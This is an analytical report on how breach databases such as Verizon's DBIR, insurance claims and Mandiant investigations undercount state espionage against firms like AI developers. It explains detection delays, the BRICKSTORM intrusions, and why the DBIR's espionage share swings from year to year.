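# What breach databases and cyber insurance claims can and cannot say about how often companies are spied on

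## What are these sources, and what number does an AI developer need from them?

Breach databases record computer break-ins and data leaks, including who got in, how, and what they took. Cyber insurance claims are companies' requests that an insurer pay the costs of such an event. Security teams, insurers and academic researchers use both to judge how often attacks succeed and how much they cost.

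Companies that train advanced AI models need to protect their research secrets (training methods, experimental results, code) and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A foreign state might want either, and a developer deciding how much to spend on defence would like to know how often states succeed at such theft. Breach databases and insurance claims are the closest available data, but they grew out of concerns about leaks of personal data, fraud, and ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files or threaten to publish them until it pays. Espionage, meaning intrusion to obtain secrets, usually by a state, is a secondary concern in all of them.

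### The number

For its risk model, an AI developer needs the probability that a state will steal weights or research secrets from one particular firm in a given year. Failed attempts do not count, nor do intrusions that reach only other systems, such as payroll. The chronicle of 2025 at the back of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes a comparable theft. A state actor had long-term access to the development environment of F5, a maker of network equipment, and copied source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet made public.

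The rate is the number of successful intrusions divided by the number of firm-years, where a firm-year is one company observed for one year. Forty companies observed for five years make 200 firm-years, so six successful intrusions among them would give a rate of 0.03. If successful intrusions occur independently at a steady rate λ, the probability that a company has at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). This probability is close to the rate when the rate is low (just under 3% for a rate of 0.03), but noticeably lower when the rate is high (39% for a rate of 0.5).

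A base rate is the rate of theft among comparable firms (the reference class), before adjusting for what is known about the firm in question. Calculating it requires a full count of both the thefts and the firms that could have suffered one.

Verizon, whose terms much of the field has adopted, defines an incident as a security event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. An incident is a breach only if data has demonstrably reached an unauthorised party. A company that finds a spy's software on its servers but cannot show that any files left has therefore had an incident but not a breach. Where logs are poor, a real theft can be missing from the breach count for this reason.

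### Four kinds of source

The best known source is the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), which includes the F5 case. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes it every year for security professionals. The company pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law firms, police forces, government agencies and cyber insurers, and adds investigations its own staff carry out for clients. The 2026 edition, the nineteenth, covers Verizon's usual reporting year, from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. It contains more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Contributors leave out anything that would identify the victim, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular company is in the data. Verizon calls its data a convenience sample and does not claim that they represent all breaches. It says that classified breaches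 are less likely to be included and that ransomware may be overrepresented.

The contributors keep their case files in different formats, and Verizon converts them to one vocabulary, VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). VERIS describes each case by its actor, the actions the actor took, the assets affected and whether those assets lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. An actor is external, internal or a business partner, and can also have a more specific type, such as "organised crime" or "state-affiliated", and a motive, such as financial gain, ideology or espionage. If a state group tricked an engineer into opening a malicious file and then copied chip designs from a server, a coder would enter an external, state-affiliated actor with an espionage motive, social and malware actions, a server as the asset and a loss of confidentiality.

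No single VERIS label identifies the event an AI developer cares about. State-affiliated actors appear in close to 15% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, but some of them are after money. According to Verizon, North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The espionage motive also covers employees who take proprietary files to a competitor. An analyst would want the cases that combine a state actor, an espionage motive and stolen secrets, but a coder can record only what the investigators found out. Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves such cases out of its percentages, so the 2026 figures on motive are based on 18,175 breaches, several thousand fewer than the full set.

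Verizon's agreements with partners and customers limit how much of the DBIR's raw data it can release. Its staff set up the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), an open file of publicly reported incidents coded in the same vocabulary as the DBIR, for researchers and risk managers who want to examine individual cases. Verizon says on the project's page that it did this because no unrestricted raw dataset was rich enough for both research and corporate decisions. Unlike the DBIR, the VCDB names the victims. Community members contribute its records, which vary in quality. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, count more than 10,000 records, of which about 3,000 have a confidence rating of medium or high.

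Breach-notification archives exist because American states, and the federal government in the case of health data, require organisations to give notice when personal data leaks, and some authorities publish the notices. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer-privacy group, gathers notices from the Department of Health and Human Services and state authorities into one public table. According to Guo and colleagues, the part for 2005 to 2019 holds more than 9,000 incidents and is free, while later years cost money. The number of records depends on the law as well as on the attackers. Kesan and Zhang, cited by Guo and colleagues, observed that recorded breaches in the United States grew substantially once states began to pass notification laws. The archives also count events differently. When a breach at one supplier affects many of its customers, the Clearinghouse may list one event where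 the states' own files list many, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*.

Insurers collect loss data to set prices and limits. Each insurer sees only its own claims, so some pool their data. CyberAcuView, founded by major cyber insurers, runs a pool whose members contribute their claims and receive aggregated results in return. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 American claims from this pool, for events between January 2019 and October 2025; 38,181 of them have recorded losses. The claims cover only insurable losses: money lost to the attacker, business interruption, response and recovery costs, and liability to outsiders. Brokers also hold collections of claims. Insurance Journal (2026) describes one that the broker Willis analysed, with 5,500 claims from 95 countries between January 2013 and January 2026.

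Commercial loss collections differ from claims files, although insurers buy them. Advisen, a for-profit American company, compiles reports of cyber events from the news, regulators, state breach notices and other vendors, whether or not the victim had insurance. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with 132,126 events at 49,495 organisations from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of those events had both a loss figure and the company details that the models required. Theft of secrets is also hard to isolate in studies of such data. The analysis behind RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) covers 12,000 Advisen incidents and puts theft of intellectual property in the same category as disruption of business services. SAS OpRisk Global Data is a similar collection for operational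 losses in general, so researchers have to extract the cyber cases themselves.

The sources overlap a good deal, so when two of them agree, they may simply contain the same cases. The DBIR lists the VCDB and several cyber insurers as contributors, Advisen uses the same state notices as the Clearinghouse, and Guo and colleagues found the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax in several of the datasets they merged.

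### Why a share is not a rate

Most headline figures in the DBIR are shares of recorded breaches, such as the share with an espionage motive. They are not calculated from a count of firms. Ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, but Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition for Verizon, warns against the common mistake of reading this as an organisation's chance of suffering it. The percentage applies to "organizations that got breached AND detected it AND reported it".

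Suppose that in one year, out of 1,000 firms, criminals breach 45 with ransomware and states breach 5 to steal secrets. Espionage accounts for 5 of the 50 breaches, a share of 10%, and the espionage rate is 5 per 1,000 firm-years, or 0.5%. If ransomware crews breach 95 firms the next year and states again breach 5, the espionage share halves to 5% but the rate stays at 0.5%. If the same breaches had occurred among 10,000 firms, the share in each year would be the same but the rate would be a tenth as high.

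The same thing happens across industries in the real data. Verizon gives espionage as a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities and 15% at manufacturers. Utilities had 597 confirmed breaches and manufacturers had 2,713, so those percentages come to roughly 420 and 410 espionage cases. These counts are approximate because the motive is not always known. They are nearly equal, but the espionage share is almost five times as high at utilities because manufacturers had many more breaches motivated by money. Estimating the risk to a single utility or manufacturer would also require knowing how many of each the contributors were in a position to observe. A change in the espionage share between editions of the DBIR does not by itself show that states have become more or less successful.

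Martin-Vegue advises readers of Verizon's DBIR to take the pattern for their industry as a baseline and adjust it up or down using evidence such as their own history of attacks or the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. This is a sensible way to decide which kind of attack to prepare for, but it won't produce an annual probability, because the baseline isn't one. Martin-Vegue also tells readers that the DBIR does not give an organisation its overall chance of a breach.

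Insurers are better placed to calculate a rate because they know how many policies they have sold. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy. With annual policies, this is close to claims per firm-year. But it doesn't count thefts that lead to no claim.

### The recording chain

Even with a perfect count of firms, the thefts themselves would have to get into the data. Guo and colleagues take from Sasha Romanosky, who carried out the Advisen study at RAND, a description of how cyber datasets come about: someone detects an event, someone reports it, and someone records it. Espionage needs one more step, because an investigator who finds an intruder must also work out what the intruder was after. With the vertical bar standing for "given", the whole chain is:

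**recorded cases = true cases × P(detected) × P(recognised as espionage | detected) × P(disclosed | recognised) × P(recorded | disclosed)**

"Recorded" here means recorded as espionage. If nobody works out an intrusion's purpose, a database may still list it as a breach with an unknown or wrong motive. "Disclosed" means that the victim or an investigator told someone who supplies the source. That is a regulator for the notification archives and an insurer for claims data. For the DBIR, telling a contributing forensic firm is enough, and the sample contains some breaches that never became public.

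Ransomware passes every step easily. The attackers announce themselves with a demand that also reveals their motive, and the victim, with its systems locked and personal data leaked, goes to its insurer, its regulator and often the press. Quiet copying of secrets can fail at every step, because the original files stay in place, the intruder benefits from staying hidden, and the victim may have no duty to tell anyone. Without a notice, a claim or a news story, the people who compile these sources have nothing to enter. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022), in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, write that a large proportion of incidents never become public, especially those that involve no protected data. Model weights and research notes are not usually protected personal data.

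Because the factors multiply, moderate losses at each step produce a large loss overall. Suppose, for illustration, that an espionage case has a 50% chance of passing each of the four steps and a ransomware case has a 95% chance. One in sixteen espionage cases would then reach the database, compared with about 81% of ransomware cases. If 160 firms had suffered each kind of attack, the database would hold 10 cases of espionage and 130 of ransomware. Espionage would make up 7% of the recorded cases, when its true share is 50%. An analyst who divided the 10 recorded espionage cases by the correct number of firm-years would still get only one-sixteenth of the true rate.

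## How does late discovery keep espionage out of the data?

A breach has to be detected before it can be recorded. Ransomware crews may hide for days or weeks while they spread through a network, but they always reveal themselves eventually because they have to demand a ransom. Spies never have to reveal themselves. When a spy has logged in with an engineer's stolen password, copying files looks much like the engineer's ordinary work. Spies also have a reason to stay hidden, since a victim who discovered them would close the way in and could replace any passwords or fix any flaws that the stolen files exposed.

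That leaves two ways for the victim to find out, neither of which has to happen by a set time. Its own staff may notice something odd, or an outsider such as a police force, a security firm or a business partner may warn it, which investigators call external notification.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The most recent figures come from Mandiant, the part of Google that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. High-tech companies made up 17% of the investigations, more than any other industry. The sample leaves out companies that suspect nothing, because they have no reason to call in an investigator.

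Mandiant reports dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection. The median for all investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was nine days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage. The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and want to keep drawing a salary. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to espionage and these workers.

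Mandiant also records how each client learned of the intrusion. It reports these figures separately for ransomware and for all other intrusions, but not for espionage alone.

| Mandiant investigations, 2025 | Ransomware | Everything else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker told the victim | 44% | 10% | 14% |
| Another outsider told the victim | 15% | 37% | 34% |
| Victim found it | 41% | 53% | 52% |
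| Discovery within a week | 48.1% | 40.5% | 41.5% |
| Discovery after more than six months | 3.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Discovery after more than a year | 0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The middle column includes payment fraud, the North Korean workers, and thieves who steal data without locking anything and then ask for money. Those thieves presumably account for most of the 10% of cases in which the attacker told the victim. Spies don't tell their victims, so nearly all discoveries of espionage must come from the victim's own staff or from an outside warning. Outside warnings tend to come late. The median dwell time was 25 days for clients that learned of an intrusion from an outsider and nine days for clients that found it themselves.

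Detection figures have improved a lot since 2011, when the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases was 416 days and 94% of clients learned of the intrusion from outside. By 2025 the share who learned from outside, including from ransom notes, had fallen to 48%. Companies have probably become better at watching their networks, but ransomware also lowers the median dwell time because it adds many cases that are discovered within days. The overall median could therefore fall even if companies caught spies no sooner.

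Mandiant also reports that espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before. Each group counts once, whether it broke into one company or thirty, so the figure measures neither the share of intrusions that were espionage nor how often companies were spied on.

Older data from Verizon also suggest slow discovery. Verizon's *2020-2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020) pools roughly 1,600 espionage breaches from the 2014 to 2020 editions of the DBIR. Verizon knew the discovery time for only 125 of them, about 8%, and the rest could have been discovered faster or slower. Among those 125, discovery took months in 30% of cases and years in another 39%. The median case therefore took months, which is compatible with Mandiant's 122 days. Verizon also warns that espionage is hard to detect and under-reported, so the true number of espionage breaches may be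 much higher.

### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which Google published in September 2025, describes a campaign in which the intruders stayed hidden for more than a year on average. It covers break-ins at American organisations that Mandiant had investigated since March of that year. The victims included law firms, technology companies, and suppliers of online software and outsourced business services. BRICKSTORM is the intruders' backdoor, a program that lets them return at will. Google attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC5221 and to related groups, all with suspected links to China.

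The average dwell time of 393 days is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise, and it comes from a single campaign by unusually careful operators. It is not directly comparable to Mandiant's median of 122 days.

Many companies rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that runs on laptops and servers and watches for suspicious behaviour. Many network appliances cannot run EDR, and security teams often fail to monitor these appliances or even to list them. The intruders put BRICKSTORM on such appliances, then moved to vCenter, the system that manages a company's VMware virtual machines, using valid passwords they had probably captured along the way.

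In at least two cases, the intruders used vCenter to clone important servers, including ones that stored passwords. They could read files from the clone's disk without switching the clone on, so its security software never ran. They usually deleted the clone soon afterwards. In several investigations, the intruders also logged in to the victim's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files.

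In several cases the intruders also removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups. After one victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a new copy set to stay dormant until a date months later.

These methods also made it harder for outsiders to warn other victims. A security firm that learns the internet address of an intruder's control server can look for other companies in contact with it. But Yoder and colleagues found no control domain or malware sample used against more than one victim. Google instead published a scanner and patterns for recognising BRICKSTORM, and several of its customers found the program by searching their backups for such patterns. Discoveries can therefore bunch together after somebody releases a new tool, even if the break-ins were spread over several years. That alone could change the espionage share from one edition of the DBIR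 to the next.

### Intrusions with no dwell time

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody found. Suppose spies break into five companies. Three find the intrusion, after 50, 122 and 400 days, and two never do. An investigator who sees only the three known cases reports a median of 122 days. The median across all five is 400 days, because the two undiscovered intrusions rank as the longest.

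Measured dwell time will also be too short if the intruder has wiped the first months of evidence or the company has stopped storing it, because investigators can date the start of an intrusion only from the earliest evidence that survives. Both errors make espionage look quicker to find than it is. They matter less for ransomware, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves while most of the evidence is still fresh. Mandiant's typical delay of 122 days covers only the spies its clients caught, and the typical delay for all spies is probably longer.

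### A dataset that closes at the end of the year

Annual publication can leave out more cases if a file includes only intrusions that began and were discovered in the same year. An intrusion that begins in January then has almost twelve months to be discovered, while one that begins in December has only a few weeks. Such a file would miss few intrusions if discovery usually took a few days, but most of them if it usually took a year.

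The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that intrusions begin evenly over T = 365 days and that the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with mean m. In an exponential distribution, the chance of discovery on any given day stays the same however long the intruder has been inside. An intrusion that begins on day t has T − t days left, so the chance that someone finds it in time is 1 − e^(−(T − t)/m). Averaging over every possible starting day gives:

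**fraction found by year's end = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))**

With a mean discovery delay of 400 days for espionage, a spy who enters on 1 January has about a 60% chance of being found by 31 December. The chance is 37% for a spy who enters on 1 July and 7% for one who enters on 1 December. Averaged across all entry dates in the year, it is 34%. For ransomware, with a mean delay of 10 days, the average chance of discovery by 31 December is 97%.

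Now suppose 1,000 intrusions begin in the year, 200 of them espionage and 800 ransomware, so the true espionage share is 20%. By the end of the year, the victims have found about 69 of the espionage cases and 778 of the ransomware cases. Espionage therefore makes up about 8% of the cases in the file.

The 400-day delay is close to the BRICKSTORM average, so it represents a slow kind of espionage. Mandiant's medians for 2025 were 122 days for espionage and nine for ransomware. If delays still follow an exponential distribution, those medians imply means of about 176 and 13 days. By year-end, 58% of the espionage intrusions and 96% of the ransomware intrusions would then have been discovered, and espionage would make up 13% of recorded cases, still well below the assumed 20%. Mandiant's medians cover only intrusions that somebody found.

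Whether the DBIR loses cases in this way depends on whether Verizon assigns them to the year the intruder got in or the year the victim found out. The Cyber-Espionage Report gives the window of the 2020 edition as October 2018 to October 2019, which fits either rule. In the same report, discovery took years in 39% of the cases with a known discovery time. Those cases could not appear if the DBIR accepted only intrusions that began and were found within the same twelve months. Verizon must therefore either date at least some cases by discovery or add late ones to earlier years, so the fall from 20% to 8% is a worst case for the DBIR.

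If Verizon dates cases by discovery, intrusions that take a long time to find appear in later editions. If the number of intrusions were the same every year and all were eventually found, late discoveries from earlier years would make up for those still missing from the current year, and the recorded share would return to 20%. But each edition would mix break-ins from several years and lag behind any change. If espionage doubled every year and the mean delay stayed at 400 days, the discoveries in any one year would equal only about 57% of the intrusions that began that year.

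If Verizon dates cases by when the intruder got in and adds late discoveries afterwards, the first published figure is too low and later revisions correct it. Keeping the illustrative file open for a second year would raise the fraction of espionage cases found from 34% to 74%, and espionage's share of recorded cases from 8% to 16%. Anyone comparing editions would then need the revised figures for the older years, and the newest year would still be the least complete.

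### When the evidence has gone

Even when a case reaches an investigator, late discovery can mean that the relevant logs have already been deleted. Logs are the records computers and network devices keep of who connected, when, and to what. Companies delete them after a set time to save storage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, gives 90 days as the standard period.

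Suppose a spy enters on day 0, copies a code repository on day 30, and is still inside when the company finds the backdoor on day 393. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, they begin on day 303. The investigator can see the backdoor and the spy's recent activity, but the records of the entry and the copying are gone. Even if the company had found the backdoor on day 122, Mandiant's median for espionage, the logs would have begun on day 32 and missed both events.

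Yoder and colleagues found that in many of the BRICKSTORM cases the intrusion had lasted longer than the logs were kept, so investigators could no longer establish how the intruders first got in. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a vice president of Mandiant Consulting (Kutscher, 2026), points out that the appliances have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools, so they may hold few traces of an intruder or of what the intruder did. An intruder on such a device can also copy data as it passes through the network, without opening a file on a server.

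Some evidence lasts longer. Windows servers keep a separate record of connections that often goes back much further than their usual event logs, and the BRICKSTORM investigators established in several cases that the intruders had downloaded code. Whether a company can prove a theft a year later depends on which systems the spy touched and what the company chose to store.

Without that proof, Verizon classes the case as an incident, not a breach. The case also drops out of Verizon's espionage figures, because a case must include a data breach to qualify as cyber espionage, as John Grim, a research head at Verizon, told a conference, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cases in which spies copied data can therefore go uncounted, along with those in which they copied nothing.

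Unproven data theft could be common. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations in 2025. In some of the other 60%, the intruders will have taken nothing, because the victim stopped them early or because they wanted only to lock files. In others, they may have stolen data without leaving a trace, but the totals don't show how many such cases there were.

Missing logs can also make a company more likely to disclose. Mandiant warns that a victim that cannot tell how far an intrusion went may have to assume the worst and announce a theft it cannot prove. An archive of breach notices would then include a theft that may never have happened. A coder who applied Verizon's definition strictly would still not count the case as a breach.

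## Why does the espionage share in Verizon's report swing from year to year?

Once investigators have confirmed a theft and recognised it as espionage, the case can count towards the DBIR's share of breaches with an espionage motive, the best-known figure on the subject. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) puts that share at 17% and calls this a 163% increase on the year before. If the increase is in the share, the previous year's figure was about 6.5%. The 2026 edition gives 13%.

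The espionage share nearly tripled and then fell by a quarter, but these swings don't show that state spying on companies changed by the same amounts. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the number of recorded espionage breaches grew by roughly 70%, and the share fell only because other breaches grew faster. Both the count and the share depend partly on what attackers do, but also on who sends Verizon cases and how much ransomware data Verizon decides to include.

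### How cases reach Verizon

Some of the DBIR's contributors code their cases in VERIS themselves, and Verizon converts the rest. Its staff also add incidents that have become public. Every night for about two months, a program adds missing labels and checks each record against the rules of VERIS. Verizon raises any problems with the contributor who supplied the record.

To enter the dataset, a case must involve a confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and at least one known type of action, such as hacking or malware. It also needs at least seven recorded details across 34 fields, but Verizon waives this rule for confirmed breaches. A poorly documented espionage case can therefore get in if somebody has proved the theft, but otherwise it may have too few details to count even as an incident.

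Some contributors send internet scans or records of unpatched software instead of breaches, and the AI company Anthropic supplied data on 793 attackers who had misused its models. The breach figures must therefore come from fewer organisations than the "almost a hundred" on the list, which doesn't show how many cases each supplied. An outsider couldn't tell if one contributor supplied a large part of the espionage total. Verizon says that its data on government victims come from a limited number of contributors, which makes those results more prone to bias.

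### More cases and a smaller share

Verizon calculates the espionage share only from breaches with a known motive, so multiplying it by all confirmed breaches overestimates the number of espionage cases. That method gives about 2,070 cases for the 2025 edition and 2,940 for the 2026 edition. For public administration, the 2026 edition counts 2,410 breaches, but Verizon knew the motive in only 1,201 of them. The 33% espionage share therefore means about 400 cases, while applying it to all the breaches would give about 800.

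With the correct totals, the two editions compare as follows.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breaches | 12,195 | 22,625 | +86% |
| Breaches with a known motive | 8,045 | 18,175 | +126% |
| Espionage share of those | 17% | 13% | −4 points |
| Espionage breaches (estimate) | 1,370 | 2,360 | +73% |
| Other breaches with a known motive (estimate) | 6,680 | 15,810 | +137% |

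Verizon rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the estimated espionage counts could be off by about 40 cases for 2025 and 90 for 2026. Errors that small don't change the overall pattern.

The counts have grown even more over a longer period. Verizon's Cyber-Espionage Report found roughly 1,600 espionage breaches across the seven editions from 2014 to 2020, or about 230 per edition. The 2026 edition alone has more than all seven combined. Verizon also collected more cases of every kind over the same years, so the tenfold increase per edition doesn't measure how much spying grew.

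The espionage share can swing more in a single industry than in the total. In construction, it fell from 23% of 252 breaches to 5% of 828. If Verizon knew the motive in every case, the number of espionage breaches would have fallen from 58 to 41. Even if the number had stayed at 58, the share would have dropped to 7%, because the industry's total breaches more than tripled. The share also fell by more than half in the Information and Professional sectors, which might include an AI developer.

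### Breaches with no known motive, and breaches with two

The motive is missing for about 4,150 breaches (34%) in the 2025 edition and 4,450 (20%) in the 2026 edition. Many of these are presumably accidents, such as an employee sending a file to the wrong person, which have no motive to record. Such errors caused 1,449 breaches in the 2025 edition and about 1,800 in the 2026 edition. If all of them lack a motive, each edition still has roughly 2,700 deliberate breaches with no recorded motive, which is more than the number of espionage cases in either year.

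Verizon's data don't show how many of the breaches with an unknown motive were espionage. If none were, espionage made up 11.2% of all confirmed breaches in the 2025 edition and 10.4% in the 2026 edition, so the share hardly changed. Among breaches with a known motive, it fell from 17% to 13%, but much of that fall occurred because Verizon knew the motive in a larger part of its cases in 2026. One likely reason is the growth in ransomware, where the motive is obvious.

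A breach can also have two motives, and VERIS lets a coder record both. Verizon's "System Intrusion" category covers complex break-ins, including most ransomware. In the 2025 edition, 85% of breaches in this category had a financial motive and 24% had an espionage motive. Those figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% of the breaches must have had both. In the 2026 edition the figures are 88% and 12%, which add up to 100%, so it is possible that no breach had both.

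Some state hackers also work for money, and Verizon's 2025 edition found a financial motive in about 28% of incidents involving state-sponsored actors. Perhaps fewer of them combined espionage with moneymaking the following year, but a change in how incidents were coded would have the same effect on the figures. If coders entered both motives for a state group's break-in one year and only the financial one the next, the espionage share would fall even though the group had done nothing differently. The published totals aren't enough to tell which happened.

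### How much ransomware Verizon lets in

Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who don't pay, so researchers can collect thousands of cases without any help from the victims. In the 2025 edition, attackers had announced 96% of the breaches for which Verizon knew how the victim found out. Verizon had so many ransomware cases that year that it used only a sample of them, to keep them from overwhelming everything else. The ransomware and espionage shares in that edition therefore depended in part on how large a sample Verizon chose.

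For the 2026 edition, Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and on major extortion and espionage campaigns. Ransomware breaches rose from about 4,730 to 9,380, judging by the published shares and totals. If Verizon had kept ransomware at the 2025 number and left every other case in, the 2026 edition would have had about 13,500 breaches with a known motive. The 2,360 espionage cases would have made up 17.5% of them, so the espionage share would not have fallen from 17%.

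Conversely, if Verizon had taken in twice as many ransomware cases for the 2025 edition, espionage would have made up 11% of breaches that year instead of 17%. Both calculations simplify by treating every ransomware case as having a known financial motive and no espionage motive, but a few exceptions would not change the results much.

The growth in ransomware is large enough to explain the whole drop in espionage's share without any decline in spying. Verizon was also collecting more espionage cases in bulk, which pushed the share up, and something other than ransomware may have pushed it down.

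Some of the ransomware cases may not be real. According to Verizon, gangs recycle old breaches, copy each other's victims and invent new ones to seem more successful. Verizon compared the number of victims each gang had named with the number of payments that reached the gang's cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, there were about 9% as many payments as victims. Verizon had expected a higher figure, and it suspects that a significant part of the victim lists could be fabricated. Still, removing one in ten ransomware breaches from the 2026 edition would raise the espionage share only from 13% to 13.7%.

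### Who contributed that year

Verizon attributes the jump to 17% partly to changes in its contributors. In the same 2025 edition, breaches caused by employees' mistakes fell, as did breaches in education, and Verizon thought a different set of partners was a more likely reason for both declines than real improvement.

Ransom payments provide the clearest evidence of how much contributors matter, because Verizon has published the median payment for 2024 twice. The 2025 edition reported $115,000. Verizon then added several contributors that negotiate with gangs, make payments or track the gangs' wallets, and the 2026 edition reported $150,000 for the same year. The payments had already happened, so the 30% increase came entirely from Verizon having data on more of them.

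A similar check for espionage would compare only the contributors that supplied cases in both years. If the share had risen among them too, the increase would be more likely to reflect a change in attackers' behavior. Outsiders can't run this check because the public figures don't separate cases by contributor.

A single hacking campaign can also change the share. In July 2025, according to the chronicle in the 2026 edition, Chinese groups used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into hundreds of networks. Verizon doesn't break its espionage total down by campaign, but if 300 of the 2,360 cases came from one campaign, removing them would lower the share to 11.5%. Whether the SharePoint victims appear in the data may depend on whether somebody compiled a list that Verizon could use.

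Espionage rose from 9% to 19% of retail breaches with a known motive, against the overall trend. The 2026 edition had only 806 retail breaches, so 19% is at most about 150 cases. One campaign against software that many shops use, or one new data contributor with retail clients, could account for most of the increase. Verizon suggests that more sophisticated attackers have taken an interest in the industry, which may be right.

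### What the margin of error leaves out

Verizon gives a maximum margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches in the 2026 edition and explains that this covers only the random error that comes from sampling. For a share p among n breaches, the usual formula for a 95% margin is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

This gives a margin of about 0.8 points either way for the 17% in the 2025 edition and 0.5 points for the 13% in the 2026 edition. By this measure, the four-point drop is much too large to be due to chance.

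The formula assumes that each breach is a separate random draw from all breaches, but Verizon's cases arrive in batches, such as a response firm's year of work for similar clients or a list of all the victims of one campaign. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 18,175 breaches had come in 91 batches of about 200, and that every case in a batch had the same motive. The sample would then be equivalent to 91 independent observations, and the margin of error would be about seven points either way, so a four-point drop could easily be chance.

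Verizon's data are probably somewhere between these extremes. Even a corrected margin of error would cover only chance variation in which batches arrived, not cases that never had a chance of arriving, such as the classified breaches that Verizon says are less likely to reach it, or intrusions that nobody has found.

### Regions

Verizon's figures vary much more between regions than between years. These are from the 2026 edition. The percentages for motives can add up to more than 100 because some breaches have two motives. "Secrets" is the VERIS label for highly sensitive information, the kind an AI developer would want to protect.

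| Region | Confirmed breaches | Espionage motive | Financial motive | Secrets stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 2,855 | 36% | 70% | 30% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6,060 | 27% | 76% | 24% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 718 | 11% | 90% | 24% |
| Northern America | 8,426 | 3% | 98% | 8% or less |

Northern America's espionage share was only 3% partly because the region had so many financially motivated breaches, more than 8,000 compared with about 2,000 in Asia-Pacific. But that can't be the whole explanation. Northern America had at most about 250 espionage cases, so even with only 2,000 financially motivated breaches, its espionage share would have been at most about 11%, less than a third of Asia-Pacific's.

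Disclosure law is another possible reason, though ransomware probably lowers the espionage share of American cases more than breach notices do. The notices that American states require could add many cases that have nothing to do with spying, but then personal data should appear often in Northern American breaches. It appears in only 9% of them, compared with 34% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The American cases mostly involve "internal" data, a label that Verizon says coders often use for ransomware when it isn't clear what the gang took.

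Contributors differ between regions too. Those in Asia-Pacific include the national cyber agencies of Singapore and Thailand and a Malaysian government agency, which probably see more state hacking than an insurer does. In an essay for the 2026 edition, David Koh, who heads Singapore's agency, describes an intrusion into the country's telecommunications networks by UNC3886, a group linked to China. The operators noticed the intruders and told the authorities, and more than 100 people from several agencies joined the response. Since Koh's agency contributes to the DBIR, a case like this could easily end up in the data. American government bodies such as the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also contribute, but the government may keep its most serious cases classified.

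Verizon thinks the high figure for Asia-Pacific reflects both its contributors there and the region's politics. Some of the gap is probably a real difference in whom states attack, but the data don't show how much. They also don't show that spies have little interest in American technology companies; the BRICKSTORM victims were American.

The column for stolen secrets may not be separate evidence that espionage is more common outside Northern America. Coders may often enter "secrets" because they have already decided that a case is espionage. The shares of breaches with an espionage motive and with stolen secrets are close in several industries: 71% and 68% at utilities, 33% and 30% in public administration, and 21% and 19% in education. Latin America is an exception, with secrets stolen in 24% of breaches and an espionage motive in 11%.

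The worldwide share can also change when the regional mix of recorded breaches changes, even if no company's risk does. Weighting the four regional espionage shares by each region's number of confirmed breaches gives a combined share of 16.6%. This is higher than Verizon's 13% because the method ignores missing motives and leaves out breaches with no recorded region. With the regional shares held fixed, the combined share would fall to 12.3% if a new contributor doubled the number of Northern American breaches, or rise to 19.2% if the new cases doubled the number from Europe, the Middle East and Africa instead.

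Verizon says its data used to lean towards North America and that it has spent the past two or three years widening its coverage elsewhere. The wider coverage would tend to raise the espionage share and may be one of the contributor changes behind the jump to 17%.

### Utilities and small businesses

Utilities have the highest espionage share of any industry in the 2026 edition, at 71%. They account for under 3% of all confirmed breaches but perhaps as many as 18% of the espionage cases. The 2025 edition combined utilities with mining and reported an espionage share of 55%. Combining them for 2026 gives about 64%, so the share was high in both years. However, the number of utility breaches nearly tripled, from 213 to 597, and many of the additional cases could have come from a campaign or a new source.

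Small businesses, which Verizon defines as organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, are at the other end. The 2026 edition includes 7,152 breaches of small businesses, and the recorded motive was financial in 100% of them. If espionage had been as common among these breaches as in the full dataset, it would have been the motive in several hundred.

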